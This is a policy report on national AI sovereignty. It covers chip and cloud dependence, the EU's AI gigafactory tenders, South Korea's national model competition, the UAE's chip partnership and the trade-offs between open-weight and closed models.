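For translation, document searches and routine office work, a country could probably manage with the model it already had for three to five years, and its chips might wear out before the model stopped being useful. Software companies and research laboratories would be at a disadvantage sooner, perhaps within a year, because their foreign rivals would be using models that could take on far longer projects. A cyber-defence agency would have only months, because its tools would stay the same while its opponents kept getting better ones, including stolen or resold access to the newest closed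 models.

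## Who controls the chips and data centres?

A country can keep a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro indefinitely, but it needs chips to run it, and almost every country buys those chips abroad. This is the most serious objection to relying on open models. A ministry that switches from Claude to Qwen no longer needs Anthropic, but if it runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, it depends on two other American companies, and the US government has authority over them too. Tsai accepts much of this, since he told Europe to build its own data centres, which it has only begun to do.

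### Where the computing power is

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The figure comes from data that Epoch AI published in June 2025, in which the United States alone had about three-quarters of the total. Economists at the US Federal Reserve put the EU's share at around 5% that year.

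These shares are about eighteen months old and are based on where the chips are, not who owns them. An Amazon data centre in Ireland counts as Irish, so the figures probably understate American control.

The concentration matters most for training, because running an existing model takes far fewer chips. A ministry of 5,000 people might need 64 H100s, including spares, to run Kimi K3. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) rates JUPITER, a German supercomputer and the most powerful of the EU's public AI machines, as equivalent to about 24,000 H100s. JUPITER could therefore run Kimi K3 for about 1.9 million office workers who each asked ten questions a day. They would need many more chips if they used agents that worked for hours at a time.

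### From the lithography machine to the cloud account

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan, using memory largely from South Korea. TSMC prints the finest patterns with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The finished chip needs software, a cooled building, a lot of electricity and someone to operate it.

| Link | Main suppliers | How supply could stop | When a country with a working data centre would feel it |
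|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The Dutch government refuses export licences | After a year or more, as new chips become scarce |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | A blockade, a war or an earthquake | After months, when orders don't arrive |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Washington refuses export licences | At its next order |
| Chip software | Nvidia (US) | Nvidia stops providing updates | After months, when a new model needs a newer version |
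| Building and electricity | Mostly local companies | The grid fails or runs short | At once, apart from backup power |
| Cloud operator | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | The operator closes the account | The same day |

ASML gives Europe some power over the United States, but it works slowly. If Washington stopped selling AI chips to Europe, the Dutch government could block ASML from selling new machines to the factories that supply American labs. Those labs would keep the chips they already had, while Europe would immediately stop getting new ones. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which Washington could withhold in return.

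The United States has already planned limits on chips for some of its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, which gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped most other countries' imports of computing power. The eighteen did not include 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland and Greece. Each of those 17 had a basic limit of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, which companies could apply to exceed. The Trump administration cancelled the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Its November 2026 rule on rented chips targets Chinese companies, not Europe.

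Chips a country has already installed keep working after an embargo, though some fail each year. When Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3 in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, roughly one in twelve would have failed each year. At that rate, a country that started with 1,000 chips and couldn't replace any would have about 770 after three years and 650 after five. In practice it would probably keep more, because engineers can fix some faults and everyday use is gentler than training.

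A government could also try to build controls into the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making exported AI chips able to report their location. That would not by itself let anyone switch a chip off. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, but buyers can't easily check that.

A cloud customer has much less time to react. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Nayara would have kept its email throughout if it had run its own mail server.

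### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

CNAS has tried to measure how much governments' AI projects depend on foreigners. The first edition of its Sovereign AI Index, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 countries and regions, according to the newsletter consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The index leaves out the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which explains the method, sets three conditions for including a project:

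- The government has made a formal commitment, such as a law or a contract, and has contributed money or other resources. A press release about a "strategic partnership" is not enough.
- The project is meant to serve national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
- The public contribution is at least $2m for computing, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, the researchers judge by the project's scale and by evidence that public money reaches it.

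Computing projects must also be physically in the country or its region, and all projects must have been new or active since December 2022. Buying ready-made access to a commercial model doesn't count.

By August the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that 80% of the projects added in the first half of the year were for infrastructure, such as data centres. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, had working programmes for computing, models and data.

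In April, 69% of the projects had disclosed at least one foreign partner. By August the share was 63%, and four-fifths of those projects involved an American company. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Abu Dhabi's $3.54bn Sovereign AI Cloud, for example, keeps government data inside the emirate, but it runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the American company Oracle operates it.

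The fall from 69% to 63% doesn't prove that countries are becoming more independent. CNAS counts anyone who supplies essential technology as a partner, including chipmakers, but it can only count suppliers a project has named. Spain's planned 1HealthAI centre, for example, lists only Spanish and EU partners, but it hasn't specified its chips and will probably have to buy American ones. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

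The index also gives a $2m cluster the same weight as Abu Dhabi's cloud, although the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments have disclosed. Its percentages therefore show how common foreign partners are, not how much of the world's national computing depends on them. Some of the announced projects may never open.

CNAS is right that a national data centre doesn't end the dependence, but shifting it from cloud services to chips can still help a lot. A government that rents from an American cloud could lose its service today, while one that owns American chips would have years to find a replacement. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Countries that buy American AI can decide how to configure it and which rules govern its use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud stay largely under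 American control.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's main answer is to pay for "AI gigafactories", data centres several times larger than its present ones. It opened bidding for seven of them on 30 July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to spend about €10bn of public money and attract €20bn of private investment. Only three of the seven sites must have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), although press reports said all of them would.

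| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum final size, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum EU funding per site | €500m | €1bn |
| Deadline for bids, as of early December | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The required sizes are given in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A current Nvidia chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, so a large site might need only 40,000 current chips. Agence Europe reports that the smaller sites can also start with 25,000 processors and expand later. In November the EU began asking for more powerful chips, which pushes bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

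The public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is mostly a promise to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and its member states commit to the purchase in advance but pay only when a site is running. The EU's part can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the member states must at least match it. If the equipment cost €3bn, the EU could promise up to €510m. The companies would have to raise the whole sum first and find other customers for the remaining capacity. The EU has committed only €1bn so far, and another €4bn depends on its budget from 2028.

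Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to arrive. The EU had received none by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, and moved the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). That proves little, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days. But the EU has since extended the deadlines for both the smaller and larger sites again. Some member states needed more time to approve their share of the money for the smaller sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the larger sites needed more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

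The EU expects to choose the winners early in 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of its contract being signed. If the contracts are signed by the spring, Europe could have its first gigafactory by the autumn of 2028.

The seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run Kimi K3 for about 47 million office workers under the same assumptions as for JUPITER. That would meet much of Tsai's condition for running open models. It would help less with training, because the sites belong to different groups, and Elon Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 chips at a single site in Memphis in 2025.

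### How European would they be?

The EU requires each gigafactory to be led by a company or public body under European control, and to keep its data in the EU, out of reach of foreign courts and security services. Chinese companies can't take part, while American, British, Japanese and Indian ones can, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026). Alibaba therefore can't help build the data centres its chairman recommends, though the ban on Chinese bidders wouldn't by itself stop a customer from running Qwen in one.

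The rules for chips are looser. Operators may buy them from Europe or from "likeminded countries" (CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*), and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Those letters may help Europe get a place in the queue for chips, but Nvidia can't promise that the US government will always allow the export.

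The sovereignty rules also have an exception for large foreign customers. Open Future, a European think tank, points out that American cloud companies can rent capacity in a gigafactory and sell services from it that don't have to meet all the rules. The operators may need these customers, since European demand may not fill the sites at first. But chips rented to a company like Microsoft aren't available to European manufacturers.

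### Neoclouds and electricity prices

Two of the neoclouds that Tsai praised, Nscale from London and Verda from Helsinki, have joined Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia and the energy-storage maker Skeleton to bid for an AI gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). They would spread it over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, 2026, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*).

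Neoclouds offer a European alternative to Amazon, but they depend on American companies as both suppliers and customers. Nvidia sells chips to Nscale and Nebius and has invested in both. Nebius agreed in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing worth at least $17.4bn, and Nscale agreed a month later to provide Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia chips in Europe and the United States. Such contracts help neoclouds borrow and grow, but they also mean that in a shortage a small Italian manufacturer could have to compete with Microsoft for its local supplier's chips.

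Electricity is another European weakness. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a Commission report that power in the EU can cost two to three times as much as in the United States and China. This raises the cost of AI only modestly, because the chips are so expensive. With its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, or 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. Paying 15 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6 adds about $1,100 a year, or 6% of the $17,500 it costs to rent the chip at $2 an hour. For 100,000 chips, however, the difference is $110m a year. Waiting for a grid connection can do more harm, since it takes several years around Amsterdam, Dublin and Frankfurt, and the chips lose value in the meantime.

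### The same Qwen model in three places

Suppose an Italian gearbox maker wants to use Qwen4-35B-A3B, Alibaba's new open model, to read its inspection reports. The model is small enough that the company can easily run it in its own building. It could also rent a machine from a European neocloud, or use one of the cloud regions Alibaba is opening in Europe.

| | Its own machines | A European neocloud | Alibaba's cloud in Europe |
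|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data? | Its own staff | Its own staff and possibly the neocloud's | Its own staff and possibly Alibaba's |
| Who can stop the service? | Italian authorities | The neocloud, or a government with power over it | Alibaba, or the Chinese or European authorities |
| Which foreign laws reach the operator? | Usually none | American law, if the neocloud does business there | Chinese law, through the parent company |
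| What can the company do if the service stops? | Repair or replace the machine | Move the model elsewhere | Move the model elsewhere |

A cloud operator can read a customer's files even if they are stored encrypted, because the model has to work on the decrypted text. Recent Nvidia chips can keep the data encrypted in memory, so the operator's staff can't see it. That helps with the middle and right-hand columns, but the customer then has to trust Nvidia's design.

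A neocloud's headquarters is a poor guide to which laws apply to it. Nebius is based in Amsterdam, but its shares trade on Nasdaq and it has data centres in the United States, so American courts may well have jurisdiction over it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Europe. A Microsoft manager told the French Senate in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee American authorities would never get French citizens' data without French consent. A neocloud that operates only in the EU carries much less of this risk.

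Alibaba's European customers have a similar problem with Beijing. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, while EU privacy law restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities. If Beijing asked for a European customer's files, Alibaba would have to break one law or the other, and the customer can't know which.

Washington also has some control over Alibaba's European cloud. Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in Germany. Alibaba may therefore have to serve its European customers with older American chips or its own.

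Because Qwen4-35B-A3B is open-weight, the gearbox maker could move it from Alibaba's servers to Verda's if the EU and China had a dispute, which it couldn't do with Qwen4-Max.

### Are Chinese chips a second source?

Customers find it hard to leave Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to control Nvidia's chips. Programs written for CUDA don't run on other makers' chips without changes. On 18 July 2026 T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design unit, published SAIL, the full software for its Zhenwu AI chips, for anyone to use. ChinaTechNews's *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (2026) notes that Huawei did the same in 2025 with CANN, the software for its Ascend chips. T-Head estimates that programmers can adapt SAIL to the main AI frameworks in less than seven days, though getting a model to run fast is harder than getting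 it to run.

Publishing SAIL gives its users the same protection as publishing a model's weights. They can read the code, fix it and keep using it if Alibaba stops maintaining it. But the software is little use without Zhenwu chips, which a country would have to import. Alibaba announced a more powerful AI chip in September (Euronews' *Alibaba’s AI push reaches deeper into Europe* (2026)), but American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make, and Chinese companies want most of them. Beijing could also stop the exports.

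A European buyer would face American pressure too. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to produce them. The department might take the same view of Zhenwu chips. A German carmaker with factories in Alabama would be reluctant to take that risk. The gigafactories can't use Chinese chips unless the EU decides to treat China as like-minded.

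For now, buying Chinese chips would make Europe dependent on a second supplier without giving it much of an alternative to the first. Depending on two suppliers can still be safer than depending on one if the two are unlikely to refuse to sell at the same time and the buyer has already tested its models on both kinds of chip. A European laboratory could run those tests with a few dozen Zhenwu chips, if Alibaba would sell them. AMD is a more practical alternative to Nvidia today, but it has to obey the same American export rules.

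Spare American chips would be better insurance against an embargo. At about $30,000 each, 1,000 H100-class chips would cost $30m. They would lose value as better ones appeared, but a government could use them for ordinary work in the meantime and would not need anyone to approve another export.

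## What other routes are countries taking?

Countries that don't want to rely on foreign open models can bargain for access to closed ones, train their own models, alone or with other countries, or accept a chip-producing country's terms in return for hardware. Tsai's claim that open source is the only way is wrong if any of these routes gives a country AI sovereignty.

### Agreements with closed labs

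In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments local data centres, local data storage and versions of ChatGPT for public services. Estonia began giving ChatGPT to secondary-school pupils that autumn. In October 2025 OpenAI let British business customers keep their data in the UK, and the Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT for 2,500 of its staff.

The German plan went further. In September 2025 OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for German public bodies, due to start in 2026. It would run on about 4,000 AI chips at Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology in German data centres. A ministry would get a better model than any it could download, a German company would run the service, and the files would stay in Germany. If privacy is the ministry's main worry, this arrangement may be enough.

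It offers much less protection against losing access to a model. In June, companies that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the order applied to the model's supplier, so the customer's choice of platform didn't matter. A similar order to OpenAI would also cut off a German ministry that uses its models through Delos.

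### Closed models on the customer's own servers

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's building with no connection to the internet, and since 2025 it has offered its closed Gemini models on it. NATO's communications agency bought this kind of system in November 2025. Google can't remotely switch off a disconnected system, so the arrangement gives a customer much of what Tsai promises from open models.

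Google protects the weights, so the customer can't freely inspect them, retrain them or move them to another company's machines, as it could with Qwen. If Washington ordered it to, Google would have to stop sending updates and spare parts. Washington could also block the model's export at all. The Biden administration's cancelled framework of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

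Mistral offers something similar without an American supplier. It kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 private at its launch in May 2025, but business customers could run the model on their own servers with as few as four chips. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. France can therefore have a closed model that no foreign government can recall, although it is weaker than the best American ones and runs on American chips. An Italian ministry with the same contract would still depend on a foreign company and foreign law, although many Italians would prefer depending on France to depending on Washington.

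### Can a promise bind Washington?

A lab can promise to keep serving a customer only for as long as the law allows, while a government can promise more, though most such promises are political. For example, the United States and Britain signed a technology agreement covering AI in September 2025, but it creates no legal obligations. The United States suspended work on it three months later over trade disagreements.

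By October the EU hadn't received even an informal assurance. A treaty would be stronger, but trade treaties usually let a government set them aside on national security grounds, which Washington cited in June.

Woodward and Rogoyski still advise governments to negotiate. They want the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy when it cuts them off. Such terms would make a sudden cutoff less likely and give users such as hospitals time to switch. They also suggest that allies bargain with their own strengths, such as Dutch lithography machines. But the most useful concession would be a copy of the model's weights on a country's own servers, because the country would still have the model if the agreement failed.

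### South Korea's competition

South Korea has tried harder than most countries to train its own models. In June 2025 it announced a competition to build a national model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign lab. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe how it worked. The original target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen groups applied and the government chose five, planning to test them every six months and eliminate the weakest until two remained. The total budget was about $350m. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips for three of the teams and spent about $45m on data.

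The first round ended in January 2026 with a dispute over Alibaba's technology. Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, had built a model that could take in images and sound. Its encoders, the separate neural networks that turn a picture or recording into numbers the language model can use, came from Alibaba's Qwen. Their licence allowed this, but the science ministry disqualified the company. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that teams could use open-source tools but had to start every part of the model with fresh weights and train it themselves. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry hadn't made clear beforehand what the teams could borrow, and it decided only after they had submitted their models that foreign designs were acceptable. Naver accepted its disqualification and didn't try to rejoin.

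Another team, the start-up Upstage, faced a more serious accusation from the head of a rival company, who alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by Z.ai in Beijing. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts at a public meeting, and its accuser apologised.

Alibaba couldn't have withdrawn encoders that Naver had already downloaded, so disqualifying Naver did nothing to protect South Korea's supply. The rule tested whether a team could build every part of a model itself, an ability that would matter if Chinese companies stopped publishing models.

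The ministry brought in a small start-up, Motif Technologies, for the second round. All four teams published their models in July. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, give the sizes of the models and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Team | Model | Weights | Index score | Result in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 250 billion | 37 | Through |
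| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | Through |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | Through |

Motif's model scored highest on the index but was eliminated because the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, which cut its 16-point lead over LG to four. It lost the rest of that lead in the scores from expert judges and users. Compared with the averages the ministry gave at its briefing, reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026), Motif was about two points above average on all the benchmarks together, but nearly two below with the judges and three and a half below with users. Some people suspected Motif of training its model for the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorising.

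In *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Lee (2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Kan and colleagues side with Motif, pointing out that the users knew whose model they were testing and may have favoured famous companies. They also heard that the experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, which is an odd worry because the rules required Motif to publish the model. The ministry defended its weighting, and the same three teams were still in the project in October.

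Many governments could afford to train a competent model from scratch. Motif has fewer than 30 employees, and Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for its model, including experiments, cost about $15m at current prices. That figure excludes salaries and data. In September, Kan and colleagues called the model the best open one from outside China, although users liked it less than its index score would suggest.

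### What the leading edge costs

By autumn the South Korean government thought its competition was too small. Ministers had seen from Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, how quickly the best models were improving. In October they announced a second programme with 4.7tn won ($3.5bn) of public money, which private companies have to match. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9tn won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest would buy training data. That is about $290,000 per chip, so the sum probably covers much more than the chips.

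*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the government planned to invite applications as soon as parliament passed the budget, which it expected in December, and to choose companies around February 2027. The original competition continues, and its two winners are also due in February. Two academics question the plan in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to drop the national model if the new programme produces a better one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

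Nam says the aim is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. South Korea would spend $3.5bn of public money to reach the level of models that anyone can already download. In return, it would get a model with no foreign training and engineers who know how to build the next one. A country that only wants a good assistant for its tax office doesn't need to pay for either.

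Woodward and Rogoyski cite two trends that make the cost hard to estimate. The cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. But better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model like Motif's that cost $15m this year might cost about $5m next year. A determined country can always afford to build last year's model, but keeping up with the newest ones gets more expensive every year.

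South Korea also shows how much a home-made model can rely on open source. The teams trained their own weights but could use foreign designs and open-source tools. They had to publish the results, but publishing doesn't give South Korea more control, since it could use and change a private model just as freely.

### Sharing the work

Few countries can spend as much as South Korea, but several could do so together. European universities and companies have already built EuroLLM, a family of open models that covers all 24 official EU languages. They trained the 9-billion-parameter version, released in December 2024, on about 4 trillion tokens, using 400 H100 chips in a public supercomputer in Barcelona. The project was not meant to match the best models of its day, but it gave speakers of small languages such as Maltese and Latvian a model that no single university would have built for them.

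A larger project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Its budget is €37.4m, about what Thomson Reuters' team spent adapting one Qwen model. The EU could afford far more. Its economy is roughly eleven times the size of South Korea's, so matching South Korea's effort in proportion to GDP would cost almost $40bn.

Agreeing on how to spend the money would be harder. Each country would want some of the data centres and research jobs, and a single government could delay a decision that an American lab would make quickly. Each country would also depend on its partners for the shared model unless it had its own copy of the weights. The partners could exchange copies privately or publish the weights. Publishing is simpler, but it would also give the model to attackers.

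Countries can share computers without sharing a model. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a supercomputer in India with Emirati funding and American chips. India gets computing power without paying the full cost, but it has to stay on good terms with the Emirati and American governments.

### What the United Arab Emirates gave up

The United Arab Emirates chose to become a close partner of the United States in return for chips. The two countries announced an AI partnership in May 2025, after the UAE had made some concessions. G42, the UAE's main AI company, had sold its investments in China and begun replacing Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5bn in it in 2024.

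The partnership includes a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. According to news reports, the plan is to supply up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Emirates also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Woodward and Rogoyski put the country's AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 at about $148bn. They list limits on cooperation with China among the terms it accepted.

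In return, the country has obtained computing power that it would never have got through its size alone. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each chip is equivalent to two and a half H100s, the full 35,000 would have more than three times the computing power of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. The Emirates' AI university has also trained its own reasoning model, so the partnership hasn't stopped the country from building models.

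But Washington decides on each batch of chips, and the first approvals came months after the May announcement. The Emirates can keep using the chips it has installed, as any owner of American chips can, but it has made it harder for itself to turn to China if the next licence doesn't come. Few other countries could offer as much money for the same terms.

### A mixture, and what it costs

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries should combine several routes. They recommend negotiating access to the best closed models, running some models at home, keeping an open-weight model in reserve and sharing computing with neighbours. They also put money into training people and into ordinary security work, such as updating software. For a country with no frontier lab, they give rough costs:

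| What the country gets | What it pays for | Rough cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
| Control over data and rules | Laws and staff to protect data and audit AI systems | Modest | Foreigners see sensitive data |
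| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for local languages and important fields | Under $10m per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Testing and talent | Independent tests and training for the people who run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country can't judge or use what it buys |

Suppose a country spends $100m on machines, fine-tunes three models at $5m each, and pays $30m a year for testing and talent. Over five years that comes to $265m, about a thirteenth of what South Korea's government plans to put into its frontier programme. The model budget looks low for a beginner, since Thomson cost about $40m in all, but later models cost less once a team exists.

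Organisations need to practise switching to their reserve model regularly. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to use two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to test the switch to an open-weight model on domestic machines. In practice, the two producing countries are the United States and China, and many European ministries won't send confidential work to a Chinese service. Those ministries could use Mistral as their second supplier.

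Running two systems need not cost much. Under the earlier estimate, a ministry of 5,000 would spend $335,000 a year to run a small open model on rented chips, including the cost of engineers, and another $300,000 to buy answers from Moonshot's online service. An American lab might charge more, but even at twice Moonshot's price the ministry would pay $935,000 for both systems, well below the $1.72m it would cost to run Kimi K3 itself.

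Britain comes fairly close to this strategy. It has committed £2bn to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and has backed British AI companies with a £500m fund. It also tests the best models at its AI Security Institute. A group of British firms is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to release it in late 2026. But a single cluster for training a frontier model uses 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. Britain still depends on Washington for access to the best models, a weakness that Woodward and Rogoyski consider mostly a diplomatic matter.

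### Is using AI more important than owning it?

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, believes that countries worry too much about who builds the models. In a January 2026 report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, it argued that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI that already exists. The institute considers domestic computing important for essential services, but thinks most countries can't match the frontier labs and don't need to.

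A month later, the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) applied the argument to open models. The institute expects most of the economic value to come from adapting AI and building it into existing work. National models built from scratch are often a poor use of money because they soon become outdated. The institute would rather see money spent on people who can adapt any model, good national datasets, and tests of whether a model suits a particular job. It also warns that open models don't end a country's reliance on foreign chips and clouds.

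Ukraine is fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model. Because the country is at war, it has good reason to choose what works soonest. In the foreword to the institute's report, acting digital minister Oleksandr Bornyakov writes that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Officials have also added an AI assistant to the government app, Diia, which more than 23 million people use. The assistant can carry out some services.

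The institute is right that a country should start using AI before it owns a model, and rough numbers support this. If wider use of AI added 0.5% to Italy's output of about €2.2tn, each year of delay would cost €11bn, far more than the €200m a year that the risk of a cutoff cost in the earlier example. But a country that uses AI in every hospital and tax office has much more to lose from a cutoff than one that has barely started, so the case for a reserve model gets stronger each year as use spreads.

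The institute also has an interest here, because it has received very large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle. Oracle sells cloud computing to governments, so it gains when they use more AI, whoever owns the model.

### What the European Union has decided

Most of the EU's measures are still proposals, but its AI Act already spares developers of free and open-source models some paperwork. The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, particularly open source, but doesn't oblige them to.

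On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. It is part of a package on technological independence that also revises the EU's chips law, as Hale (2026) reports in *EU reveals new plans to cut reliance on US and Chinese tech*. A European Parliament briefing from 18 November, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), still lists the act as in progress. Members of the parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technology and help European companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Some non-EU companies call the proposal discriminatory.

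The act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels of assurance. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), a report for Open Future, finds the rules weaker than they sound. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level. The second level would still admit "sovereign clouds" that involve the big American companies. The third would generally exclude foreign control, but the Commission could make exceptions for countries it approves. The assessment covers dependence on foreign software but not hardware, so a cloud that runs on Nvidia chips could pass. Public bodies would have a duty to encourage open source, and Irion wants to strengthen it so that they have to consider open source first. Open Future campaigns for public and open technology, so one would expect it to want stronger rules.

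The EU's proposed rules on high-risk suppliers could matter most for Tsai's advice. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict technology from such foreign suppliers in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. The main targets were telecoms equipment makers such as Huawei. If the final law also covered AI models, a European hospital might have to remove a Qwen model, even though Alibaba itself could not withdraw a copy the hospital had already downloaded.

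### What each route protects against

None of these routes removes the need for foreign chips, so the table leaves that problem aside.

| Route | Withdrawal of the model | Foreign access to data | Falling behind | Loss of control over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement for access to a closed model | Weak, because the supplier's government can overrule it | Partial, if a local company runs the service | Strong while access lasts | Weak, because the supplier can change the model |
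| Closed model on the country's own servers | Fairly strong, within the terms of the licence | Strong | Depends on updates | Partial, because the version stays fixed but the country can't freely retrain it |
| National model from scratch | Strong | Strong | Weak without billions of dollars | Strong |
| Model shared with other countries | Strong if every partner has the weights | Strong if each runs it at home | Better than alone, but unproven | Fairly strong, though partners have to agree on the training |
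| Partnership with a chip producer | Depends on the model | Depends on who runs the data centre | Strong while licences continue | Depends on the model |
| Foreign open-weight model, run at home | Strong for the downloaded version | Strong | Depends on new releases | Partial, because the country can retrain it but can't see the original data |
| Closed model with an open-weight reserve | Fairly strong, with a worse service after a cutoff | Strong for work kept at home | Strong while access lasts | Partial, and only for work on the reserve model |
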